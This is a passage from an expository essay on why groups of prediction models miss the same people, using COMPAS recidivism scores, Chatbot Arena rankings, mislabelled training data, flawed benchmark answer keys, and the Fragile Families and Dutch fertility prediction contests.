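The size of the uncovered group is a poor substitute for this comparison. Suppose a model scored everyone without prior offences at the average of 0.38. About 605 of the 2,085 re-offended, and all 605 would be uncovered at λ = 0.4. If the developers corrected the score to 0.29, it would match the group's re-offending rate, but the same 605 people would still be uncovered. For the young men, a correction from 0.50 to 0.60 would shrink the uncovered group from all 1,101 to about 440. Both corrections fix an error of about ten percentage points, but only the second moves a score across the margin.

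### Checking the profile on other people

If an auditor draws up a profile by looking at the uncovered people, it will tend to pass this test on the same data even if it means nothing. Suppose 1,000 people live in 50 districts of 20, and each person has a true risk of 0.3 and a score of 0.3. On average, six people per district will have the outcome and be uncovered, but the district with the most will typically have about 11, an observed rate of 55% against a predicted 30%. An auditor who noticed this cluster and tested the district on the same data would report a large blind spot, even though another 20 people from the district would, on average, have the outcome at the usual rate of 30%.

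Auditors usually guard against chance findings by splitting the sample. They find the profile in one half, write down the rule that defines it, and compare predicted with observed rates in the other half. Neither half should include anyone from the models' training data. When Zhang and Neill held out half of the data in their studies, the significant groups showed a smaller bias in the same direction. They expected the bias to shrink, because the largest gap found in a search is partly due to chance.

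The fourth group shows why this check is worth making. Its gap of 17 percentage points is the largest in the table, and it remained significant after correcting for the number of groups searched. But there is no obvious reason why the score would overestimate women with a rank of 3 or 6 and not those with a 4 or 5, so this combination of ranks looks like one a search would find by chance.

The COMPAS study is rather small for such a split. Half of the 1,235 defendants would include about 136 people under 25, and their observed re-offending rate would have a sampling error of about eight percentage points either way, nearly as large as the gap Zhang and Neill found for young men. Researchers could instead train the models five times, leaving out a different fifth of the data each time, so that all 6,172 defendants were scored by models that had not been trained on their data. Half of that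 sample would include about 680 people under 25, and the error would drop to about four points.

### Five chatbot rankings against five random ones

Chance has the opposite effect when an ensemble is varied and confident, because almost everyone can then have at least one model that predicts them well by luck. The Arena study in the same paper, which covers 89,193 decisive votes on 52 chatbots, is an example.

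The study's 389 rankings use the Bradley–Terry method, which gives each chatbot a single score, fitted to make the past votes as probable as possible. The probability that one chatbot beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. On the usual Elo scale, a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance of winning.

Moondra and colleagues convert a 400-point gap to 10-to-1 odds in one place and to a 73% chance of winning in another. Their published results fit only the first conversion. Their global ranking runs from 867 to 1144 points. Under the second conversion, even that full range would give the favourite only a 67% chance, yet the ranking gives the winner at least 70% in about a tenth of the votes. The difference affects one of their main claims. They write that only 50 points separated the first chatbot from the fiftieth on Arena's website, which they convert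 to a 53% chance of winning. The first conversion, which is the usual one, gives 57%.

Apart from the global ranking, Moondra and colleagues fitted each ranking to a group of at least 50 votes that shared a language, language family, task, or a combination of these. At λ = 0.35, a ranking covers a vote only if it gives the winner at least a 65% chance. At that setting, five of these rankings together covered over 96% of the votes, while the global ranking covered 21%. The five were fitted to votes on Thai prompts, Dutch creativity, Japanese maths, Arabic code and Romanian domain knowledge. The researchers conclude that nearly all users belong to one of five clusters of preferences.

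Five random rankings would do just as well. If the 52 chatbots are put in random order, with scores spaced widely enough that the higher chatbot in any pair is given at least a 65% chance of winning, the ranking has a 1/2 chance of placing the winner of a given vote above the loser and so covering that vote. Five independent rankings all miss a vote with probability 1/32, so together they cover 31/32, or 96.9%, of the votes. A single random ranking covers about 50%, more than twice as many as the global ranking fitted to the data.

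A result of 96% is not evidence of five clusters, because rankings without any information reach 96.9%. The five real rankings may still contain information. They resemble one another to some extent and give less confident predictions for closely matched chatbots, and both lower coverage. Cross-entropy, the measure of error used to train the COMPAS models, would show that the random rankings predict poorly, because it penalises misplaced confidence. A random ranking that gives its favourite a 65% chance in every vote has an average loss of 0.74, worse than the 0.69 from giving both chatbots 50% every time.

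The global ranking's low coverage has a similarly ordinary explanation. Moondra and colleagues report that about 72% of decisive votes cancel out, meaning each is matched by an opposite vote on the same pair of chatbots. The more popular chatbot in a pair therefore won about 64% of the votes on average. If 64% is the right probability for a pair, a ranking that assigns exactly that probability will cover none of the pair's votes at λ = 0.35, because coverage requires 65%.

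Votes can also cancel without any division into camps. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes two constructed populations who rank six chatbots. In one, 60% of people share one order and 40% hold exactly the reverse. In the other, tastes are scattered over ten different orders. Every pair of chatbots gets the same 60–40 split in both populations, so nobody could distinguish the populations from those totals. Yet a list of the top three includes each person's favourite in the scattered population, while in the divided one it consists of the 40% camp's three least-liked chatbots.

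### Confident rankings from a few dozen votes

Moondra and colleagues have other evidence that language matters. Rankings fitted to language groups have a much wider spread of scores than the global ranking or rankings fitted to random groups of votes, and they give higher probabilities to the winners within their own groups. This would be good evidence that people who write in the same language share preferences if the random groups were the same size as the language groups, but the paper does not state how many votes the random groups contained.

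Small samples produce extreme scores. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) explains that when one competitor has won all its comparisons, its best-fitting Bradley–Terry score is infinite. With 50 votes on 52 chatbots, each chatbot appears in about two votes. Even if every vote were a coin toss, a chatbot that appeared in two would win both a quarter of the time, so many small groups will contain unbeaten chatbots.

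Some comparisons may be missing altogether. Among the votes on Italian creative writing, chatbot A beat chatbot B and chatbot C beat chatbot D, but nobody compared A or B with C or D. The fit still ranked all four, as Moondra and colleagues acknowledge.

The reported spreads look like an effect of small group size. The paper describes the spread within language groups as two orders of magnitude wider than the global spread, which is 277 points. A spread a hundred times wider would be 27,700 points, which means odds of about 10^69 to 1 in favour of the top chatbot over the bottom one. A few dozen votes could not justify such certainty. The task groups are large because they combine all languages, and their spreads are narrow like the global ranking's, as size alone would also produce.

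*Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) describes adding two fictitious games for each competitor, one won and one lost. This keeps every score finite and pulls competitors with few games towards the middle. Even with these extra games, 50 votes are very few. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which uses data from the same platform, puts the number of votes needed for a stable ranking of one category at 3,000 to 5,000.

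The 50 votes may come from fewer than 50 people. LMArena (2025), as the platform was then called, says that users can keep voting within one conversation and that about 30% of votes are such follow-ups. The longest conversation in its data has 118 votes, more than twice the minimum for a group. Moondra and colleagues treat each vote as a separate user because the data do not identify voters. A ranking for a rare language could therefore reflect the preferences of only one or two people.

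### What a held-out test would settle

All the coverage figures come from the same votes used to fit the rankings. A held-out test, which would fit the rankings to some of the votes and score them on the rest, would probably find some real differences. Frick and colleagues trained a language model to read a prompt and produce a separate Bradley–Terry ranking for it. On 41,507 held-out votes, its predictions beat the average leaderboard's by several times the margin by which the leaderboard beat a coin toss. This shows that the best chatbot depends on the prompt, but it doesn't show that voters fall into a few groups by language.

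Held-out votes can also reveal a blind spot in the strict sense. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) used 1.8 million Arena votes to test a prediction from choice theory that when two chatbots are near-copies, people compare them on the few details that differ, so the votes should be more lopsided than the scores imply. Votes between versions of the same chatbot were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores predicted. On held-out votes, the usual scores put the odds between related chatbots about 9% too close to even, and a small correction roughly halved the error. The gain on newly released chatbots was too small for their test to confirm. Anyone could apply their rule before a vote, and they checked it on every pair that fitted, as still needs to be done for the profile of the 203.

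For the language rankings, the test would have to keep all the votes from one conversation on the same side of the split. Otherwise, a ranking fitted to some of a person's votes could score well on the others by matching that person's taste. This is easy to do because LMArena's data include an identifier for each conversation. The comparison would also need random groups with exactly as many votes as each language group, and the same protection against infinite scores.

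If the Thai ranking predicted new Thai votes better than both the global ranking and the rankings from random groups of the same size, Thai users would have distinct preferences. If it did no better than the random groups' rankings, its confidence came from having few votes. Cross-entropy would be the right measure for this comparison.

The result would also affect which chatbots a company should offer. Moondra and colleagues estimate that, at λ = 0.2, six chatbots chosen by their method satisfy 39% of votes, against 21% for the top six in the global ranking. But most votes compare only two chatbots, which might not include any of the six, so the researchers infer the voter's opinion of the others from the 389 rankings. Any false confidence in the small groups' rankings therefore affects these percentages too.

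Repeating the original coverage calculation on new votes would not show whether the rankings predict better than chance, because five random rankings would cover 96.9% of those votes too. The test has to score each vote with a single ranking, chosen using something known before the vote, such as the language of the prompt.

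## Wrong labels and overlapping classes: cases every algorithm misclassifies

All these tests compare predictions with the recorded labels and treat the labels as correct. If a label is wrong, good models will disagree with it, and adding more good models will not help. Decades ago, machine-learning researchers used this to find suspect labels: they suspected a label when several different algorithms all disagreed with it. The cases they picked out form an uncovered group, since no algorithm's prediction is near the label.

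### Consensus and majority filters

Brodley and Friedl (1999), in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, describe a way to remove mislabeled cases before training a model. They split the data into parts, train several algorithms on all the parts but one, and use them to classify the cases in the remaining part. They repeat this for each part, so that every case has a prediction from each algorithm, trained without that case. A consensus filter then discards a case if all the predictions differ from its label, and a majority filter discards it if more than half do.

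A filter can discard a correct label or keep a wrong one. Suppose three algorithms each misclassify 20% of the correctly labelled cases and each reproduce 20% of the wrong labels, and their errors are independent. The consensus filter discards 0.2³ = 0.8% of the correct labels, but it keeps 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8% of the wrong ones, because it keeps any label that at least one algorithm reproduces. The majority filter makes each mistake 10.4% of the time.

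Real algorithms share many of their errors. Brodley and Friedl tested a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a linear classifier on five datasets, after deliberately swapping some labels between classes that people easily confuse. One dataset had satellite observations of land cover at 3,398 locations, and the filters screened the nine-tenths of them used for training:

| Labels swapped | Filter | Correct labels discarded | Wrong labels kept |
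|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | Consensus | 6% | 14% |
| 3.5% | Majority | 16% | 5% |
| 29% | Consensus | 10% | 66% |
| 29% | Majority | 29% | 37% |

With 3.5% of labels swapped, the nearest-neighbour classifier alone would have discarded 18% of the correct labels. If three algorithms had that error rate and their errors were independent, all three would reject the same correct label only 0.6% of the time. The actual rate was ten times that. The consensus filter, which discards a case only when all three algorithms misclassify it, discarded about 266 cases, of which only 92 (35%) had swapped labels. Some of the other labels may have been wrong from the start, but many were probably correct labels that none of the three algorithms could predict.

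The majority filter did badly on a dataset on bush fires in Australia, where the task was to grade each day from 1 (no fire) to 8 (severe fire), mostly from weather readings. Before the researchers had swapped any labels, it discarded about 95% of the fire days, leaving 49 of 972, but only 16% of the days without fire. A decision tree trained on the filtered data was still more accurate than one trained on all of it, because about 70% of days had no fire and predicting "no fire" was usually right.

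Brodley and Friedl suspected that the readings could not separate the grades of severity, or that people had assigned the grades subjectively. They thought it very unlikely that anyone had recorded a fire on a day without one. The filter had therefore removed nearly all the days that a fire service would most want to predict.

### Nine algorithms and 190,000 cases

*An Instance Level Analysis of Data Complexity* by Smith, Martinez and Giraud-Carrier (2014) examines how common it is for every algorithm to misclassify a case, and why it happens. They used more than 190,000 cases from 64 datasets. To avoid choosing algorithms that behave almost identically, they measured how often each pair of 20 common algorithms made different predictions, sorted similar algorithms into nine groups, and took one from each. The nine included a decision tree, a neural network and a classifier based on the five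 nearest neighbours.

They trained each algorithm on nine-tenths of a dataset and tested it on the remaining tenth, changing the tenth each time until the algorithm had classified every case. They did this five times with different random splits, so that one unlucky split would not make a case count as hard. All nine algorithms misclassified the same 2.3% of the cases, and 17.5% were misclassified by at least half of the algorithms. Only 38.3% were classified correctly every time.

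If each of the nine algorithms independently misclassified a random 30% of cases, all nine would be wrong on only about four of the 190,000 cases. In fact, all nine were wrong on 2.3%, or more than 4,000. Part of the gap arises because some datasets are hard for every algorithm, but some cases are also much harder than others in the same dataset.

Smith and colleagues measure this with instance hardness. For a case with features x and label y, and n algorithms,

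hardness = 1 − (1/n) · Σ pⱼ(y | x)

where pⱼ(y | x) is the probability that algorithm j gives to the recorded label. If the algorithms give only yes/no answers, hardness is the share of them that misclassify the case. Person E in the first section's table had the outcome and scores of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.20, which makes E's hardness 0.70. Person B's scores of 0.30, 0.65 and 0.20 give a hardness of 0.62, nearly as high, although model 2 covers B. Hardness averages over all the models, while coverage depends only on the closest one.

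To find out why cases are hard, the researchers compared hardness with several simpler measures. One is k-disagreeing neighbours, the share of a case's k most similar cases that have a different label. If a 23-year-old with one prior offence re-offended, and four of the five most similar defendants did not, the value is 4/5 = 0.8.

Class likelihood measures how typical a case's features are of its label. For each feature, it takes the share of cases with that label that have the same value as this case, then multiplies those shares. Suppose 20% of re-offenders are in their early twenties and 30% have one prior offence. The young man's class likelihood is then 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06. If the shares among non-re-offenders are 25% and 40%, his likelihood under the other label is 0.10, so his features are more typical of people who did not re-offend. The calculation treats the features as independent,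 which they rarely are.

Both measures estimate class overlap, the extent to which cases with different labels have similar features. For a yes/no outcome, Smith and colleagues define a case's overlap as the probability of the other label given its features, minus the probability of its own. A re-offender whose true risk was 0.3 has an overlap of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and a non-re-offender with the same risk has an overlap of −0.4. The true risk is unknown, so the researchers needed substitutes.

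The measures of overlap had the strongest correlations with hardness. Some of this is built in, because several of the nine algorithms classify a case by its neighbours and another multiplies likelihoods, as the overlap measures do. But the pattern also held for the other algorithms when the researchers examined them individually, so overlap seems to be the main cause. Overlap is also the source of irreducible error. Very few of the overlapping cases were exact duplicates, with only 204 cases in the whole collection sharing all their features with a case that had a different label.

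Cases outside their dataset's largest class were harder to classify, with an average hardness of 0.41, compared with 0.16 for cases in it. Smith and colleagues concluded that rarity adds to the effect of overlap but does not make a case hard by itself. When similar people have different outcomes, most algorithms predict the more common outcome.

None of these measures can distinguish a wrong label from a true exception. The young man with four disagreeing neighbours may really have re-offended, or a clerk may have attached someone else's arrest to his record. His features, label and neighbours are the same in both cases, so any calculation that uses only those will give the same result.

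### Wrong answer keys in tests of language models

Much of the recent evidence comes from benchmarks, the question sets researchers use to test language models, because an answer key is easier to check than an arrest record. In a benchmark, the label is the key's answer to each question. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave 3,076 medical questions to twelve models from six companies. All twelve missed 107 questions (3.5%), and on 94 of these at least eight models chose the same answer.

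The researchers then had a newer language model check the answer key for 612 questions, mixed so the model could not tell which ones the twelve had missed. They counted an answer in the key as faulty only if a second reviewer, instructed to defend it, also rejected it.

| Questions | Checked | Faulty | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve models missed | 107 | 65 | 61% |
| The four leading models disagreed | 445 | 60 | 13% |
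| All twelve models answered correctly | 60 | 0 | 0% |

Only 18 of the 65 faulty answer keys were plainly wrong. Most of the other questions were ambiguous or had a second answer that was just as good. The 61% may also be too high, because no clinician checked the verdicts. Nananukul and Kejriwal warn that models trained on overlapping web text can share a mistake, and the model that checked the answers could share it too.

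Human experts have found similar or higher shares, though they reviewed cases that a single model had failed. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to review questions on which one leading model had failed every attempt. Across three benchmarks drawn from existing exercises and exams, the model was at fault in only four of 152 cases. Some questions or keys were defective, and in other cases the scoring program had rejected a correct answer. One program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key gave the equivalent √6P/18.

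Coding tests have similar faults. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that one model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, most often tests that rejected working code over details missing from the task description. OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew its support after finding flaws in about 30% of that benchmark's tasks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

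The cancer-treatment benchmark described earlier is a striking exception, with only two wrong answers among the 80 that oncologists re-examined.

### Why the share of wrong labels varies

Much of this variation probably comes from differences in how well the models predict correctly labeled cases. Suppose 40 of 1,000 cases have wrong labels, and no model's prediction matches the label in 36 of those 40. If the task is so easy that only 1% of the other 960 cases are misclassified by every model, the uncovered group has about 10 correct labels and 36 wrong ones, so 78% of its labels are wrong. If 20% of the 960 are misclassified by every model, the group has 192 correct labels and the same 36 wrong ones, so only 16% are wrong.

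The physics questions resemble the easy task, since the model scored over 90% on all three benchmarks after the corrections. The cancer questions resemble the hard task, since the best single model answered barely a third of them correctly.

Recidivism is also hard to predict. Even if all of the roughly 46 faulty record matches expected among the 1,235 defendants were among the 203 uncovered defendants, more than three-quarters of those 203 would still have correctly matched records. An auditor who assumed that unanimous failure meant a wrong label would therefore be wrong about most of these defendants, although the assumption holds for most of the physics questions.

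An auditor with enough models of different strengths can better judge whether a label is wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) used 114 models and about 21,000 questions to estimate, for each question, how a model's chance of matching the answer key changes with its general ability. Stronger models match the key more often on a hard question if the key is correct, but tend to match it less often if the key is wrong. Of the questions where stronger models matched the key less often, 81% had a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the rest.

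Another language model supplied those verdicts, so this check is not independent either. The method also fails for the uncovered group, because there is no trend to measure when every model misses a question. Land and Bikel had to set aside questions that all the models answered alike. The method could still help with cases that only a few models cover.

### Real failures among the faulty questions

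Developers often assume that the last few errors on an old benchmark are faults in the benchmark. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* They took questions from fifteen benchmarks and inspected by hand each one that at least one leading model had missed. One question stated that someone had 14 bags of cookies and then asked how many bags there were, but the answer key listed 2. On most of the benchmarks, faults like this explained more than half of the models' failures.

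The remaining failures were real, and some had a pattern. When a question asked which of two events came second, several models named the first event more than 85% of the time. This is a blind spot in the strict sense, because anyone can recognise such a question before seeing the answer. The researchers would have lost the evidence for it if they had deleted every question the models missed. Removing doubtful cases from the training data can produce a better model, as it often did for Brodley and Friedl, but an audit that omits them loses the people it is meant to find.

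### Checking labels with outside evidence

An audit should therefore check the labels of a random sample of uncovered people against evidence that does not come from the models, before anyone profiles the group. That evidence could be the court file for a re-arrest or a later laboratory test for a diagnosis. Checking labels with another model is easier, but a model trained on the same records may make the same mistake. People whose labels prove correct should stay in the group, however confidently the models predict a different outcome.

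The sample should also include some covered people, and the checkers should not know which people are covered. Checking only uncovered people would miss wrong labels that the models happen to match. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-language model, describes an audit that removed 3,634 of 69,168 benchmark questions (5.3%) after reviewing every question that at least one strong model had missed. The report acknowledges that this method cannot detect faults in questions that all the models answered "correctly".

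Models can also match a wrong label because they have seen it before. OpenAI found that one of its newer models had solved 31 coding tasks that reviewers considered almost impossible, and there were signs that it remembered the published solutions. A single model like this in an ensemble would match many of the wrong labels, so the audit would miss those cases.

Checking only the failures also makes the models look better than they are. In the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-written questions, the review by Ansari and colleagues cut the number of questions from 202 to 116, and the leading model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. If the model had failed every attempt at the 86 removed questions, removing them alone would have raised its score to about 82%. The removals may all be justified, but a review restricted to failures cannot find questions where the model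 got credit for matching a wrong answer key.

A small sample can be enough for this check. If an auditor randomly sampled 50 of the 203 uncovered defendants and found that 10 had wrong labels, the auditor would estimate that 20% of the whole group had wrong labels, give or take about ten percentage points.

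## Life outcomes: the families that 160 research teams all mispredicted

A court file can confirm that a label is right, but it seldom shows why every model predicted something else. To look for explanations, sociologists in the United States interviewed people whom the models got wrong. They chose these people using the results of a contest in which 160 teams tried to predict the same outcomes for a set of families. The teams made their largest errors on the same families.

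### The Fragile Families Challenge

The families took part in the Fragile Families and Child Wellbeing Study, since renamed the Future of Families and Child Wellbeing Study. It follows thousands of children born in large American cities around the year 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers collected data at the child's birth and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. In 2017 they had collected the age-15 answers but not released them, so they could hold a contest in which nobody outside the study knew the results. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe the contest in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*.

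The teams received 12,942 variables about 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age 9. For half of the families they also received six outcomes from age 15: the child's grade point average (GPA) and grit, the household's material hardship, whether the household had faced eviction, whether the main caregiver had lost a job, and whether that caregiver had taken part in job training. The organisers withheld these outcomes for the other half, using some of those families for a public leaderboard and the rest for the final scoring.

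The score was R², which compares a team's squared errors with those from giving every family the average outcome in the training data:

R² = 1 − (sum of the team's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from predicting the average)

R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average. In *The unpredictability of life outcomes*, Salganik and Edin (2024) report that the best scores were 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for GPA. For the other four outcomes, the best scores were between 0.03 and 0.06. Because R² uses squared errors, these scores make the predictions look better than they were. With an R² of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than it would be from predicting the average, and with an R² of 0.05 it is about 2.5% smaller.

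The organisers also built a simple benchmark from four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured at age 9. The best submissions were only slightly better than this benchmark, and many were worse.

### Why the teams missed the same families

Salganik and colleagues drew a heatmap of the errors for each outcome, with a row for each team, a column for each family, and darker cells for larger squared errors. The dark cells lined up in columns, because every team predicted many of the families accurately and the same few badly. If the choice of technique had mattered most, some rows would have been much darker than others.

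The teams used a wide variety of methods. Yet for every outcome, the two least similar submissions were closer to each other than the best submission was to the truth. Combining the submissions therefore did not substantially improve accuracy.

Low accuracy can produce dark columns even if no family is unusual. When every team gives an event a low probability, only the families it happens to can have large errors. In the contest, the large errors for eviction, job loss and job training were all for families that experienced those events, just as the 203 uncovered defendants had all re-offended.

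The same logic applies to grades. When R² is about 0.2 and the predictions are calibrated, their standard deviation is about 0.45 (the square root of 0.2) times that of the actual grades. Predictions this close to the average will miss children at both extremes. Salganik and colleagues found that the hardest children to predict tended to be those with unusually high or low GPAs.

The review *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) concludes from the shared errors that some individuals are systematically hard to predict. The heatmaps are weak evidence for this. Each family has only one result per outcome, so a family that would be hard to predict every time looks the same as an ordinary family that had one unlikely result. The organisers also sorted the families separately for each outcome, so a dark column in the GPA heatmap and one in the eviction heatmap may belong to different families.

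### Interviews with 40 families

For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families. They focused on GPA, which runs from 1.00 to 4.00, and measured how far the contest's most accurate GPA submission was from each child's actual GPA. The submissions were so similar that if this one was far off for a child, the others probably were too.

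An earlier version of the study, *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), describes how the researchers chose the families. They took children in three cities from the 1,591 families kept for the final scoring and divided each city's children into three equal groups by predicted GPA. From each group they picked the child who had most exceeded the prediction and the child who had fallen furthest below it. They then divided the rest of the group into three bands by error and drew one child at random from each. This gave 45 families, 18 of them with extreme errors. The researchers reached 38 of the 45 and added two replacements.

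Including children with small prediction errors was a sensible precaution, because interviews with mispredicted children alone could not show whether well-predicted children had been through the same things.

Knowing a child's result could also lead an interviewer to look for a story that fitted it, so the researchers worked in pairs. The lead interviewer did not know the child's grades at 15 or the size of the prediction error. The second interviewer knew both and asked further questions only at the end. They held 114 interviews with 73 young adults and caregivers.

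One of the young adults, whom the researchers call Bella, had an untroubled childhood and married parents with steady jobs. The model predicted a GPA of 3.06, but hers was 1.50. After the age-9 survey, her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. Bella began to struggle at school and eventually dropped out.

Charles attended an online school and usually worked in the dining room, where his parents could supervise him. In the one term for which the study recorded his grades, he worked in the basement and often played video games. His GPA was 1.75, while the model predicted 3.15. His mother then stopped him from working in the basement, and he said he got As in every later year. The recorded GPA was correct, but it covered an unusual few months. A check against school records would have confirmed it, although the model's prediction may have described him better as a student.

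Lola's GPA was 3.75, higher than the predicted 3.04. When she was young, her mother was involved in illegal activities that put the family at risk. But an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning, and her grandparents provided health insurance and an address that gave her access to a better school. This support existed during the years the survey covered, but the survey did not measure it.

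The fourth case involves a question the survey did ask. At age 9, Hennessey described her relationship with her mother as "not very close", the lowest of four possible answers. In the interview, she described physical fights, being thrown out of the house, and a mother who ignored her when she needed help. No model could use the survey answer to distinguish her from other children who had chosen it. Her predicted GPA was 2.71, and her actual GPA was 1.25.

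A profile drawn from recorded features would have missed all this. It could show that uncovered children had, say, married parents and good early grades, but covered children with the same records would fit it too. Interviewers can learn how two people with matching records differ, including what happened to them after the records ended.

In the interviews, Lundberg and colleagues did not find a small set of extra questions that they thought would have greatly improved the predictions. One young man had a wealthy mentor from another state, and another had a landlord who built a gym in the basement for him, but few other children would have had such a mentor or landlord.

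The explanations also come from hindsight. People can usually find a reason for a bad year at school, and some children who lose a parent keep up their grades. Lundberg and colleagues say only that such events may have caused the unexpected results. The predictions were far off for all four children whose stories they tell at length, and the paper does not count how many well-predicted children had lived through comparable events. Without that count, researchers can use the interviews to decide what to measure, but not to estimate how much measuring it would improve prediction.

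### Irreducible error and learning error

To organise what they had heard, Lundberg and colleagues used a standard result in statistics that splits the average squared error into two parts. Call two children observationally identical if they have the same values on every recorded feature. A model has to give them the same prediction, and the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the average outcome of everyone identical to them. A prediction can therefore miss because the child is far from that average, or because the model has the average wrong. With Y for the outcome, X for the features and f(X) for the prediction:

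E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E(Y | X))²]

The first term on the right is the irreducible error, the spread of outcomes among identical children. The second is the learning error, the squared distance between the prediction and the true average of the group. The formula follows from adding and subtracting the group average inside the square on the left and multiplying out. This gives the two terms and a cross-product, which is zero because deviations from a group's average sum to zero.

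For example, suppose half of a group of identical children have a GPA of 2.0 and half have 3.0, and a model predicts 2.8 for all of them. The group average is 2.5, so the irreducible error is 0.5² = 0.25 and the learning error is 0.3² = 0.09. The squared errors are 0.64 for the first half and 0.04 for the second, which average 0.34, the sum of the irreducible and learning errors. Even the best possible model, which would predict 2.5, would be off by half a grade point for every child.

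The interviews suggested three sources of irreducible error, meaning error that a better algorithm trained on the same data cannot remove. The first is events that happen after the features have been collected, as with Bella and Charles. The second is circumstances that the survey could have measured but did not, as with Lola. The third is features that the survey measured too coarsely, as with Hennessey.

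Learning error comes mainly from having many features and few cases. The teams had 2,121 families to learn from and 12,942 variables, which would have allowed 2^12,942 combinations of answers even if every variable had been a yes/no question. If an expert could cut the list to 1,000 features and rule out everything except their separate effects and the interactions between pairs, the model would still have 500,500 quantities to estimate.

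Collecting data from more families reduces the learning error but not the irreducible error. Researchers can reduce the irreducible error by asking each family more questions, but this can increase the learning error because the model has more to learn from the same number of families.

Nobody knows how large each part was in the contest. The formula requires averages over groups of families that match on every variable, and with so many variables, hardly any two families can have matched. For the same reason, an auditor cannot tell how much of Bella's error of 1.56 grade points a better model would have removed.

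### Missing questions or unpredictable lives

In *What failure to predict life outcomes can teach us*, a commentary published with the contest's results in 2020, Garip asked whether surveys miss things that are essential to some families. If they do, the shared errors could help researchers decide what to ask next. Garip also allowed that life outcomes might be too idiosyncratic to predict beyond a certain point, and that the data might be too limited for machine learning to perform at its best.

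The interviews support both of Garip's suggestions. The survey missed things that seem to have mattered a great deal to Lola and Hennessey, but what it missed differed from one family to the next. A questionnaire long enough to cover the neighbour, the mentor and the landlord would contain thousands of questions that each mattered to only a handful of children, and a model would need far more families to learn from them. Lundberg and colleagues therefore expect poor predictions to be normal for life outcomes in surveys of this kind. The likely exceptions they name are outcomes that an earlier measurement of the same thing predicts well, and predictions over very short periods.

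Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to drawing conclusions about predictability from such results. They argue that error is irreducible only relative to the available information, and that nobody can know what people will one day be able to measure. Lundberg and colleagues also define irreducible error relative to the available information, so the disagreement is mostly about what to expect from future data. For instance, detailed records of the father's health might have raised the estimated chance that Bella would lose him. The present limit on prediction matters more for an audit, because a school or court has to decide with the information it has.

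*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a paper on what benchmark scores can prove, also rejects the conclusion that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable. Six outcomes are a small sample of what can happen in a life, and others might be easier to predict. The paper accepts the narrower conclusion that predictions from the data typically available will probably be poor overall, especially for young and marginalised groups.

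A much larger test on the same families supports this. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) reports predictions of 484 outcomes at age 15. The team, which includes Salganik, trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome and did about as well as the contest's winners on the outcomes that both studies covered. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen model was no better than predicting the average.

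A few outcomes were far more predictable. R² reached 0.63 for whether the child's biological parents were married to each other, 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income. Height is a clear example of the first exception Lundberg and colleagues named. A model that used only the child's sex scored 0.33, and adding the child's height percentile at age 9 raised the score to 0.62, which matched the best complex model.

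Cantrell and colleagues also found that scales, which combine several answers into one measure, were easier to predict than other outcomes, with a median R² of 0.06 versus 0.02. They had expected this because chance variation in single answers tends to cancel out when the answers are combined. Averaging grades over several terms should make them easier to predict for the same reason, and would have made Charles's bad term count for less.

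### Births in the Netherlands

A Dutch contest called PreFer (Predicting Fertility in the Netherlands) came close to testing the two remedies, more people and better questions, against each other. In it, 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Some teams used government registers covering the whole population's income, education, housing and family ties. Others used a survey of far fewer people that also asked whether and when they hoped to have a child.

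| | Registers | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| People in the training data with a known outcome | About 4 million | 987 |
| Share of people in the test data who had a child | 15% | 22% |
| F1 score of the best model | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Of those who had a child, share the best model missed | 36% | 34% |
| Of those predicted to have a child, share who did not | 45% | 9% |

The F1 score is high only if a model finds most of the people who have a child and is usually right when it predicts one. It also tends to be higher when the outcome is more common, which favours the survey. After Sivak and colleagues matched the rates of having a child in the two datasets, the survey model's score fell to 0.63, still no worse than the register model's 0.59. The registers' larger sample therefore did not make up for the lack of a question about plans for children. The register model gained little from training on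 more than about 100,000 people, while a model using only two survey answers about such plans scored 0.64 on the original test data.

The five best register models all missed the same 21% of the people who had a child, which is over 30,000 people in test data covering more than a million. All five were wrong about only 1% of the people who did not have a child. Sivak and colleagues tried several ways of combining the models, and none improved on the best single one.

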